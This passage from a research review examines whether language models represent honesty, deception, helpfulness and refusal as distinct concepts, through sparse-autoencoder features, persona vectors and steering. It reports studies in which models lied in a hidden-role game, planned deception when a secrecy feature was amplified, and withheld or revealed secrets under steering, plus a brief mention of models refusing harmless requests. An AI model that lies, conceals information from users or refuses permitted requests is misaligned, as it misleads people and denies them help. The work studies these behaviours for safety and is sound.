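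On spurious correlation removal, TopK scored higher than AbsTopK (0.381 against 0.330) in tests by Nelson and colleagues, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the task may favour TopK because the task deletes a concept by setting its feature to zero, and in TopK zero clearly means that the concept is absent. In a signed dictionary, zero may be the middle of a scale. Choosing between the two designs therefore partly means choosing whether to treat concepts as privative (present or absent) or as two-sided, and the evidence so far doesn't favour either for honesty.

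### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for features relevant to safety and found many related to deception and power-seeking. Some respond to people biding their time or hiding their strength, and others to treacherous turns, secrecy, or the desire to seize power. The researchers tested several features by clamping them, which means holding each at a chosen multiple of its highest observed strength. When they clamped the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user and keep a secret.

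The researchers also found a feature they describe as representing openness and honesty. They asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do while the word is still in the conversation. By default, it claimed to have forgotten. Just before this reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers clamped that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping the openness and honesty feature also produced an accurate answer.

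At least one large model has a feature labeled as honesty, and amplifying it made an untruthful answer truthful. This counts against the idea that SAEs find only the marked concept in each pair. But the result comes from one prompt, and amplifying the conflict feature had the same effect, although honesty isn't part of that feature's label. Nor does the result show that the honesty feature is active when the model answers honestly without steering. The feature might respond mainly to text *about* being open, such as advice to be frank with one's partner.

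The deception features raise the same doubt. The SAEs' training data was general text and included none of the assistant conversations used to fine-tune the model. The passages that activate these features most strongly include film dialogue about revenge and online complaints about companies. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. Their May 2024 study examined a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Later researchers have tested whether features with such labels detect or control deception in other models, with mixed results.

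### Deception features that stay silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a minority faction. They made each model the hidden leader, told it to play ruthlessly to win, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at labelled SAE features in one of Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

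Researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 features, many of them with labels about deception. Even with a feature at its minimum, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature about bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning them.

A floor effect may explain both failures, since a feature that is already at zero while the model lies can't be turned down. This limit doesn't apply to turning a feature up, and DeLeeuw and colleagues found one feature, for people falling for deception or trickery, that could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not. But they measured whether features were inactive in Gemma and tested steering in Llama, so this explanation is still a guess.

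It isn't surprising that a feature for descriptions of betrayal doesn't activate during a lie, since liars avoid the vocabulary of lying. The lies in the game may also be a poor test, because bluffing is a legitimate move and the models were prompted to win. The samples were also small, at 2 to 30 trials per model.

In a more recent study, *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) report much better control. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and had a user ask for it. They searched for relevant features by starting from prompt words such as "hidden" and "confidential" and tracing connections from feature to feature until they reached the output. They kept only the features that changed whether the model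 revealed the word when adjusted, which left 112.

Turning down the ten features that appeared most often made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning them up made it withhold the word in 21 percent of the cases where it had revealed it. Both effects were larger than for random groups of ten features from the rest of the 112.

Lim and colleagues chose their features by their effects, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues chose theirs largely by label. This difference suggests that labels are a poor guide to what a feature does, but the two studies also tested different behaviour. Lim and colleagues counted any answer that withheld the word as deceptive, so an honest refusal such as "I can't tell you that" would count. Turning the ten features up also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it, which would be unexpected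 if the features simply promoted concealment.

Their method of turning a feature down replaced its strength *x* with *x* − 5*x*, or −4*x*, which pushes the model in the opposite direction rather than just switching the feature off. The model may therefore have revealed the word because it lost a signal for secrecy or because it gained something like a signal for openness. Setting the features to zero would have tested only the first possibility.

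### Searching for one pole

Researchers cannot read through millions of features, so they find mainly what they search for. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched with "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood", all terms for the marked concept. Lim and colleagues started from words for secrecy. Templeton and colleagues list ten further features under "deception and social manipulation", none of them for honesty. They did find an honesty feature, but it isn't on the list, which suggests that they chose the listed features out of interest in possible harms and that the list can't be used as a count of what the dictionary contains.

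In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) searched more evenly. They picked 1,598 features of a Llama model by matching feature descriptions against more than 90 words and word fragments. The search terms include "honest", "truth", "sincere" and "trust" as well as "deceive" and "lying", but about fifty name some form of deception and only about a dozen name honesty or trustworthiness. English has more words for cheating than for honesty, as research on the diversity of negative information would predict. Depending on how the search worked, some fragments may also have produced false matches, such as "honest" matching "dishonest" and "lying" matching "underlying".

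The lie detector that Cundy and Gleave built from these features had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for one built from the raw activations. The detector built from raw activations also did better with only 300 labelled examples. So the selected features missed information about lying that the model's activations contain, and the same could easily be true of honesty.

Even a search using a balanced list of honesty and deception words would depend on how the features are labelled. If a feature is active whenever a model answers plainly, the passages that activate it will cover unrelated topics such as trains, soup and football, and its label might be "factual statements". In the Secret Agenda game, DeLeeuw and colleagues got the hidden leader to make guilty confessions by maximising a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which a search for honesty would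 have missed.

Filtering can remove honesty features as well. Templeton and colleagues often searched with two sets of prompts and kept the features that were active on one set and inactive on the other. If a model answers both sets honestly, this procedure discards any feature for honest answering. It would keep such a feature only if the comparison prompts made the model lie or produce text where honesty is irrelevant.

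A dictionary can also lack a feature for something the model can recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. For concrete things such as foods and chemical elements, Templeton and colleagues found that a concept probably has its own feature if it occurs more often than about once per *n* tokens, where *n* is the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, so honesty as a topic is easily common enough to have a feature. Honesty as a way of answering is harder to assess, because nobody can count how often it occurs.

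The number of honesty or deception features is not a good measure either. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A long list of deception features might therefore mean that a model distinguishes many kinds of deception, or only that the dictionary is large.

How much a failed search counts as evidence against an honesty feature depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. If we start with a 50 percent probability that a model has an honesty feature, and the search would miss an existing feature 70 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 41 percent. If the search would miss it only 10 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 9 percent. For searches built mostly around words for deception, the 70 percent miss rate is probably closer to the truth.

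## Are helpfulness and safety represented, or are they only the default?

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, another question or the rest of a forum thread. In post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings of the model's replies to make it respond as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This assistant becomes the new unmarked state, since users get it when they ask for nothing else, and a pirate's voice, a lie or a refusal becomes a marked departure from it.

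*Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a theory called the persona selection model, in which a base model learns to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Helpfulness and safety could then be traits of a character that the model represents in some detail. Alternatively, the Assistant could be only the model's default behaviour when no particular character is active.

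### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the default character lies among other characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive, and combined every prompt with the same 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the tested model played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it.

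For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. For the default vector, they averaged the activations for the same questions asked with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself".

Next, they ran PCA on the role vectors. In all three models, the leading component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. They then measured how far the default was from the nearer end of the roles' range on each component, where 0 is the edge and 0.5 is the middle. The default was almost at the edge on the leading component, at 0.03, but well inside the range on the next nine, at between 0.27 and 0.50.

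The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the mean of the fully role-played vectors. Its cosine with the leading component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering along the axis changed which character the models played. The researchers gave them roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen usually replied that it was a language model. Steered away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, an experienced software developer. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

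Steering toward the Assistant made the models respond less harmfully to prompts that assigned them a harmful character. They usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and refusals increased only slightly in some models. Steering away increased harmful responses slightly, but the models already responded harmfully to 65 to 89 percent of these prompts, which left less room for an increase.

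### What the axis measures

Lu and colleagues computed the components from the role vectors alone, so their method did not force the default to lie at the edge of the leading component. But many of those vectors came from partial role-play, in which the model still described itself as an AI. At least 102 of Llama's 377 vectors must be of this kind, because there were only 275 roles. The vectors therefore varied in how much of the default remained, and PCA may have picked up that variation.

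The axis itself is weaker evidence because it is defined as the default minus everything else. Subtracting the average role from the pirate role would also give a "pirate axis" with the pirate at one end. Only the axis's alignment with the leading component suggests that distance from the Assistant matters more than distance from the pirate.

Nor does the axis show whether the Assistant has a property that the other roles lack or the reverse. Suppose that one coordinate measures position along the axis and another measures whether the speaker is an individual or a group:

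| | Default | Pirate | Hive | Default minus average role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play adds a property | (0, 0) | (−4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| The Assistant has a property | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (4, 0) |

The axis is the same in both rows. To tell the rows apart, researchers would need a neutral point, such as text in which nobody is speaking as an assistant or a character. Choosing that point presents the same difficulty as choosing a baseline for honesty.

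There may also be more than one default. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains little of this variation. Two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If English and Swahili had the same underlying axis, we would expect a cosine between them of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93, instead of 0.378.

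The axis also tended to be longer in languages with more web text, with a rank correlation of 0.904. This would fit the frequency account, in which a model represents a concept better the more often the concept appears in its training data. But the axis is a difference between two averages, so a change in either can change its length, and Qwen also played roles less fully in languages with little text. Yoo and colleagues found a similar trend in the default state alone, so the roles can't be the whole explanation. They translated the prompts with a language model and had no human check them, which may have added other differences between languages.

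### Features of the Assistant

Sparse autoencoders can help here because their features are usually either active or at zero. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) applied them to Gemma-3-4B-IT when the model replied as itself, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or with a story.

Fifteen features across three layers brought out aspects of the Assistant when amplified. Some made other characters offer help or reassurance, and others made them describe themselves as an AI. So at least part of the Assistant seems to have its own features. Most of these features were also active when the model played a character, but they were rarely active when it wrote a story. One that made the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four characters.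 The model therefore seems to add a character to the Assistant rather than replace the Assistant with it.

The researchers found no feature that produced only the Assistant's manner of speaking, but they did find features for what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character and not as an assistant portraying one. One of these features was active in 4.3 percent of ordinary Assistant samples, 45 to 100 percent of character samples, depending on the character, and every story. Suppressing it restored the Assistant's usual way of speaking. On this evidence, the Assistant's style is an unmarked default, defined by the absence of immersion, while helping and being an AI are properties in their own right.

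Two choices in the method make the absence of a style feature less conclusive. Danilov and colleagues suppressed a feature by subtracting twice its peak strength, so, as in Lim and colleagues' experiment, the effect may come from more than switching the feature off. They also discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, to find those that distinguish the settings. A feature for clear, cooperative writing could be equally active in all of them, and would then have been discarded.

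### Before post-training

Gemma 2 27B has both a base and a chat version, so Lu and colleagues could look for the axis in the model before post-training. They fed the chat model's role-played answers to the base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's three leading components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the two models' vectors for each role were nearly identical.

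This shows that the base model already distinguishes a consultant's answers from a ghost's, but not that it shares the chat model's default. Both models were given text that the chat model had written, and how a base model usually continues a text depends on the text.

The researchers also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious ones. When the models described their own traits, they more often mentioned being friendly, kind or helpful. The Assistant end of the axis therefore had some meaning in the base models, before any assistant training. But the vector also moves the model away from unusual speakers such as mystics and ghosts, and that shift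 alone could make ordinary professions more common.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis inherits mainly an association with helpful human characters from the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. If that is right, post-training made helpfulness, an existing trait, the default and also created a new default of being an AI.

### Persona vectors

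Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control individual character traits. The method starts from a written description of a trait and takes the difference in mean activations between two groups of responses (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The best-known examples are evil, sycophancy and hallucination, all marked departures from what a chat model should do.

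Each vector is named for only one side of the contrast used to compute it. In the version of the method that Lu and colleagues used, the positive instruction for "impolite" is to give harsh responses, and the negative one is to remain polite and respectful. Subtracting the resulting vector is therefore the same as adding one for politeness, as with honesty and deception.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted separate vectors for four pairs of opposites, including evil and nurturing, and hostile and patient. Within each pair, the two vectors had roughly mirror-image effects on hostility and emotional attunement. The researchers consider this symmetry informative because they extracted the vectors independently. But each vector already contrasts a trait with its negative, so if the negative of "hostile" is much the same as "patient", both vectors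 come from nearly the same comparison.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) conclude that steering acts on deviations from a model's defaults rather than on the defaults themselves. They built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and had a judge model score responses from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with it. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. In Qwen, steering raised these traits by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 21.4 for a set of general traits that included evil and sarcasm. The task traits already scored at least 70 without steering, so the larger gain for the general traits may not mean that marked traits are represented more cleanly.

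This is a ceiling effect, the reverse of the floor effect. If a trait starts at 95 out of 100, a gain of 3.8 points is 76 percent of the possible increase, but if it starts at 70, the same gain is only 13 percent. The informative test for a default trait is to subtract its vector and measure how far the score falls, but Zeng and colleagues tested only positive strengths. Their results show which traits these models already express, but not whether the models represent resourcefulness less distinctly than sarcasm.

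*PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for Llama-3-8B, using separate vectors for the two poles of each of five personality dimensions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the steered model scored 4.46 for dependable, 4.80 for careless and 4.75 for antagonistic. The researchers attribute the low score for dependable to a ceiling effect. A ceiling effect could explain a small increase, but these are final scores, and a trait that starts high should also finish high. The two marked traits, careless and antagonistic, scored close to the average of 4.80 over all ten poles. Only the low score for dependable is unexplained, and a single trait is little evidence about defaults in general.

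Suppressing a trait is useful only if the model remains capable. Lu and colleagues measured this for a related method, activation capping, which sets a minimum value τ for an activation's component along the Assistant Axis. With **v** as the axis scaled to length 1, the method replaces **h** with

**h** + max(0, τ − **v** · **h**) **v**

An activation above the minimum stays the same. The best settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Subtracting a persona vector may harm performance more, because it usually shifts the activation at every token, including those where the trait is absent. For instance, Luikham's largest subtractions of a deception vector made the text much less coherent.

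Researchers can also use persona vectors to check whether post-training changes which pole is the default. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at successive stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model. Post-training made the model respond less to them, mostly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

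The default of not being evil seems to predate post-training. Without steering, the base model's continuations scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Most writing isn't about villains, so a base model is unlikely to produce one unprompted. Post-training made it harder to move the model away from this default. We can't tell from the vectors whether the model learned evil or its opposite first, because each vector contains both.

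### Harmful requests and refusals

Safety involves two contrasts, one between harmful and harmless requests and the other between refusing and complying. Harmful requests and refusals are the more conspicuous members of these pairs, even though "harmless" is the marked word in the first. Harmful requests and refusals usually occur together, so a vector computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones could represent either contrast, which is another case of aliasing.

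When a model makes a mistake, whether it refuses a request no longer matches whether the request is harmful. It may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, or answer a request that it should have refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to study harmfulness and refusal separately. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They then checked whether the activations for each mistake were closer to those for harmful requests the model refused or harmless requests it answered.

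| Request | Reply | Resembles, at the end of the request | Resembles, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless | Refuses | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The model thus seems to represent whether a request is harmful before it selects a reply, and harmfulness doesn't always determine the reply. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

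Later work has found similar angles in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS, where harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations accompanying a refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Refusal looks like a large, late change, as expected of a marked act, although activations tend to grow longer in later layers anyway.

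The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions can also be low because researchers take them from different tokens. A behavioural test by Zhao and colleagues avoids this problem. They described a harmless request to the model, such as one to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests. The refusal direction therefore affects the reply without making the request seem harmful to the model.

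Some evidence suggests that harm and the decision to refuse are not represented completely separately. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of detecting harmful requests, many of which read a model's activations. On a test with reworded requests, every detector that did better than the model's own refusals was coupled to the decision to refuse. Some requests also counted as answered even though the reply hedged, added disclaimers or gave a sanitised version. If a study labels such partial refusals as compliance, an apparent signal of harm in "answered" requests may come from the partial refusal.

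Refusal is also distinct from being the Assistant. Zhong and Li found that the cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis was −0.118 in a Llama model and −0.060 in a Qwen model. If the Assistant's safety were a readiness to refuse, the cosine should be clearly positive. The small values fit Lu and colleagues' finding that steering toward the Assistant mostly produced harmless answers rather than refusals. However, Zhong and Li computed their "refusal" direction from harmful and harmless requests, not from refused and answered ones, so it may partly represent harmfulness. They did compute it at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates.

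We can't tell from these directions whether the model represents harmlessness, because each one is a difference between harmful and harmless requests. There is more evidence about how varied the harmful pole is. *harmfulness directions in olmo* measured a separate direction in Olmo 3 7B from the mean of the safe requests to each kind of harm. The directions remained related during training but did not converge into one.

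Measuring different harms from the same safe requests can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose that two kinds of harm lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), at right angles from a neutral point at (0, 0). If the safe requests are centred on (−1, −1), the two directions become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. Differences in subject matter might explain why the directions stayed apart despite any such bias, since requests about fraud and requests about weapons would differ even if both were innocent.

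*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Both harmful requests and refusals are marked, so markedness alone doesn't predict whether a model will represent something in one way or several. A simpler explanation is that people can ask for harmful things in many ways, whereas developers train models to refuse in similar words whatever the topic.

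## What experiment would separate markedness from its confounds?

"Dishonest" is the marked word in the pair "honest" and "dishonest". It is also rarer, has a negative prefix and a negative meaning, and names a behaviour that developers train chat models to avoid. If a model represents dishonesty more distinctly than honesty, any of these five properties could be the reason. More data on the same pair can't separate them, because they coincide in every new example.

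Markedness and its confounds overlap in the rest of the vocabulary too. Ingram and colleagues report that in 82 percent of Zajonc's 154 pairs, the more desirable word was also the more frequent. Among words that share a stem with their opposite, a word's chance of coming first correlated at 0.79 with positive valence, at 0.59 with frequency and at −0.87 with having an affix. An experiment therefore has to rely on the exceptional pairs in which these properties don't line up.

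### Pairs that break the pattern

The table shows which word in each pair has each property. The entries for rarity are guesses that a count would have to confirm.

| Pair | Marked | Negative affix | Rarer | Negative meaning | Departs from the assistant's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest / dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |
| safe / unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
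| biased / unbiased | unbiased | unbiased | unbiased | biased | biased |
| violent / nonviolent | nonviolent | nonviolent | nonviolent | violent | violent |
| harmful / harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| independent / dependent | dependent | independent | dependent | dependent | neither |
| lost / found | found | neither | lost | lost | neither |
| formal / informal | informal | informal | informal | neither | depends on training |

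Comparing the first two rows with the next three separates marking from valence. Suppose "dishonest" shifts a model's activations 3 units further from neutral text than "honest" does, and "unbiased" shifts them 1 unit further than "biased" does. If marking adds a fixed amount *m* and negative valence adds a fixed amount *v*, then *m* + *v* = 3 and *m* − *v* = 1, so *m* = 2 and *v* = 1. If "unbiased" were instead 3 units closer to neutral text than "biased", *m* would be 0 and valence would account for the full difference in both pairs.

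In these five rows, however, the marked word always has the affix and is probably always the rarer one, so *m* still includes the effects of both. The rows for "independent" and "found" help to separate them. With enough pairs, researchers can estimate the effects together:

Δ = *m* + *v*V + *f*F + *p*P + error

For each pair, Δ is the marked word's displacement from neutral minus the unmarked word's. V is how much more negative the marked word is, and F is how much rarer it is, on a log scale. P is 1 if only the marked word has the negative affix, −1 if only the unmarked word has it, and 0 otherwise. The constant *m* is the difference that would remain if the two words had the same valence, frequency and affixes.

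Testing the trained default requires a different approach, because developers nearly always train a model toward the good pole. A first step is to run the same texts through the base model, since an asymmetry already present there can't come from assistant training. Researchers could also set the default themselves by training two copies of a base model on the same questions, one with formal answers and the other with informal ones. If departing from the default makes a concept more distinct, informality should be more distinct in the first copy and formality in the second.

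Context can reverse a default without training. Ingram and colleagues mention that warmth is unmarked for a summer holiday but marked for a ski trip. An experiment could use two stories, one in which nine of ten witnesses told the truth and one in which nine of ten lied, and then describe the tenth witness in each. The words keep their prefixes, overall frequency and usual valence, so a change in which kind of witness stands out would have to come from the expectation. If liars stand out in both stories, departure from the local default is not the main cause.

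### Where the items would come from

Researchers could use existing word lists. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2024) uses a published lexicon of 2,089 words with negative affixes, matched to their plain counterparts. The antonym list from Cao and colleagues has 192 pairs of adjectives, many of them without affixes. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) describes a set of 300 adjective, 350 noun and 400 verb pairs, with equal numbers of synonym pairs. The synonyms are useful as a control because they show how much two words differ in displacement when they are not opposites.

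Honest and dishonest are contraries, meaning that there is a middle ground between them, so the study should also record which pairs have one. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) had crowdworkers sort opposites into kinds for *Computing Lexical Contrast*, including pairs with no middle ground (open and shut) and pairs with one (hot and cold). Their data are available to download.

The number of exceptions limits the study more than the number of pairs. Only 12 percent of the unmarked words in Ingram and colleagues' data had negative valence, or about 18 of 154. If Δ has a standard deviation of 2 units across pairs, an average over 18 pairs has a standard error of 2/√18, or about 0.47. That is enough to detect an effect of 2 units, but not one of half a unit. The larger affix lexicon should contain many more exceptions, which researchers could find using the NRC-VAD lexicon. *Examining Multilingual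 Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) reports that the latest version of NRC-VAD rates 44,728 English terms for valence.

To measure frequency, researchers can use the search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024), which counts any phrase in an index of up to 5 trillion tokens. OLMo, the open model family that Merullo and colleagues studied, allows a closer match between the text counted and the text the model was trained on. Its developers released intermediate versions and tools for reconstructing the batches of training text in order, so researchers can count how often a word had appeared by a given point in training, although word counts still miss lies that nobody labels as lies.

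Human valence ratings may also miss part of what a model associates with a word. Truong and colleagues asked three models whether words with negative affixes were positive, negative or neutral, and two of them often labelled neutral words negative. "Unbiased" might therefore have some negative valence in a model even though people rate it positively.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) offer a way to measure this in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 directions, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences within ten pairs of antonyms. If the directions were unrelated, any three components would explain about 9 percent of the variation among them. The first three explained more than 45 percent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33 percent in one with 70 billion. The leading component corresponded closely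 to good versus bad. Steering a word along one direction also changed how the model rated it on the others, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the directions.

Researchers could project every word onto the good–bad direction and use the result in place of human ratings of valence. Removing that direction altogether is riskier, because being good may be part of the concept of honesty.

### From words to behaviour

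For the word-level test, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) provides a suitable template, "a {subject} is {pole}", with 100 subjects per concept. "A witness is honest" and "a witness is dishonest" differ in one word, and "a witness is tall" has the same form but is not about honesty. The tokenizers that Truong and colleagues tested kept a negative affix as its own token at most about 75 percent of the time, so a tokenizer may split "dishonest" and "unbiased" differently. Ending every sentence with the same words and recording activations at those words avoids comparing a whole word with a fragment.

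Such sentences show how a model represents descriptions of dishonesty, which may have little to do with its own lies. A second test should follow different instructions with identical replies, as Natarajan and colleagues did. The instructions should tell the model to be honest, dishonest, biased or unbiased, and each should also have a version that avoids the key word, such as "say only what you believe" for "be honest". If dishonesty stands out only when the prompt contains "dishonest", the model may be reacting to the prefix "dis-".

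If prompts end in "Yes" or "No", each answer should be correct equally often. *TopoSteer* (2026) shows that the two answers add shifts in opposite directions. Balancing the answers cancels these shifts in the average, but they still increase the spread within each class, so researchers should subtract them before comparing spreads.

### What each account predicts

The four accounts of training text make different predictions once the study includes pairs like biased and unbiased. The last row adds markedness itself, as defined by the linguists' tests.

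| Account | Measurement | Honest / dishonest | Biased / unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Distance from a neutral baseline | Dishonest further | Biased further |
| Frequency | Accuracy of a linear probe against neutral text | Honest higher | Biased higher |
| Similarity | Spread within each class | Honest narrower | Unbiased narrower |
| Negation | Component shared with other negated concepts | In dishonest | In unbiased |
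| Markedness | Distance from a neutral baseline | Dishonest further | Unbiased further |

The naming and markedness accounts make the same prediction for honesty but opposite predictions for bias. Writers point out bias more readily than its absence, but "unbiased" is the marked word. Researchers would have to check the first claim in the training text, since writers often claim to be unbiased. The frequency account also predicts that its effect will disappear among pairs whose two words are equally common.

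Researchers could look for a negation component by averaging the difference between affixed and plain words over many pairs. The affixed word would be good in half the pairs and bad in the other half, so that valence cancels. They would then check whether the difference for a new pair lies along this average. They could also test "deceitful", which has no negative prefix. If the component appears in "dishonest" but not in "deceitful", it reflects the word's form rather than how the model represents dishonesty.

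All five rows concern language that the model learned before assistant training, so each effect should appear in the base model. An asymmetry found only in the assistant-trained model would suggest that the trained default caused it.

### Several baselines

The choice of baseline affects every distance in this design, just as it affects pole share. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) held one pole fixed and varied what they compared it with. For each policy topic, they wrote a left-leaning sentence, a right-leaning one and two neutral ones. On health insurance, for example, the left-leaning sentence favours public coverage, the right-leaning one favours private coverage, and one of the neutral ones reports only that people are discussing proposals.

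The researchers computed the average difference between two kinds of sentence on some topics, then measured how much of the difference on other topics lay along the same line. When they compared left with right, 2 to 33 percent of the squared length did, depending on the model. When they compared left with the neutral discussion sentence, 57 to 65 percent did. A left-leaning view therefore looks much more consistent across topics when the comparison is neutral. But the consistent part may be the act of taking a side, since the left and right sentences on health insurance both begin with "I favor" after naming the topic, and the neutral one doesn't. A deceptive prompt compared with a recipe could look consistent for a similar reason.

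Denying one pole also differs from asserting the other. In the same experiments, sentences about a symptom of depression ("My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal") gave a line that captured 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B when compared with sentences describing delight in the hobbies, and 80 percent when compared with sentences denying the loss of appeal. So "not dishonest" would be a poor substitute for either "honest" or a neutral text.

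A study of honesty should therefore use at least three baselines:

- Unrelated text, such as recipes and timetables, avoids assuming an honest assistant but differs from both poles in topic.
- Text about honesty that takes neither side, such as a description of how courts assess witnesses, removes the difference in topic. It may lean toward deception, because people tend to discuss honesty when someone has lied.
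- The base model, given the same texts, has no trained assistant whose honesty could shift the neutral point. Researchers should compute its displacements from its own activations and then compare the results with the assistant's.

Suppose, as an invented example, that activations have two coordinates, one for the contrast between honesty and deception and one for whether honesty is the topic. In the assistant, the honest mean is (−2, 3) and the deceptive mean is (4, 3). In the base model, these means are (−3, 3) and (3, 3).

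| Baseline (invented numbers) | Neutral mean | Honest distance | Deceptive distance | Deception share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without instructions | (−2, 0) | 3.0 | 6.7 | 1.00 |
| Assistant, recipes | (0, 0) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Assistant, neutral text about honesty | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Base model, recipes | (0, 0) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.50 |

For recipes in the assistant, the displacement to the deceptive mean is (4, 3) and the contrast is (6, 0), so the deception share is (4 × 6)/(6 × 6), or 0.67.

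A researcher who used only the first baseline would conclude that honesty is just the absence of deception, while one who used only neutral text about honesty would find the two poles equally far from the baseline. The four rows together show that deception is never closer to the baseline than honesty is, but how much farther away it is depends on which baseline is used. With recipes as the baseline, deception is farther away only in the assistant, which suggests that post-training created the difference. This reading would fail if the base model didn't follow the instructions, so the study would also have to check that its continuations become more and less honest as instructed.

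### Random labels

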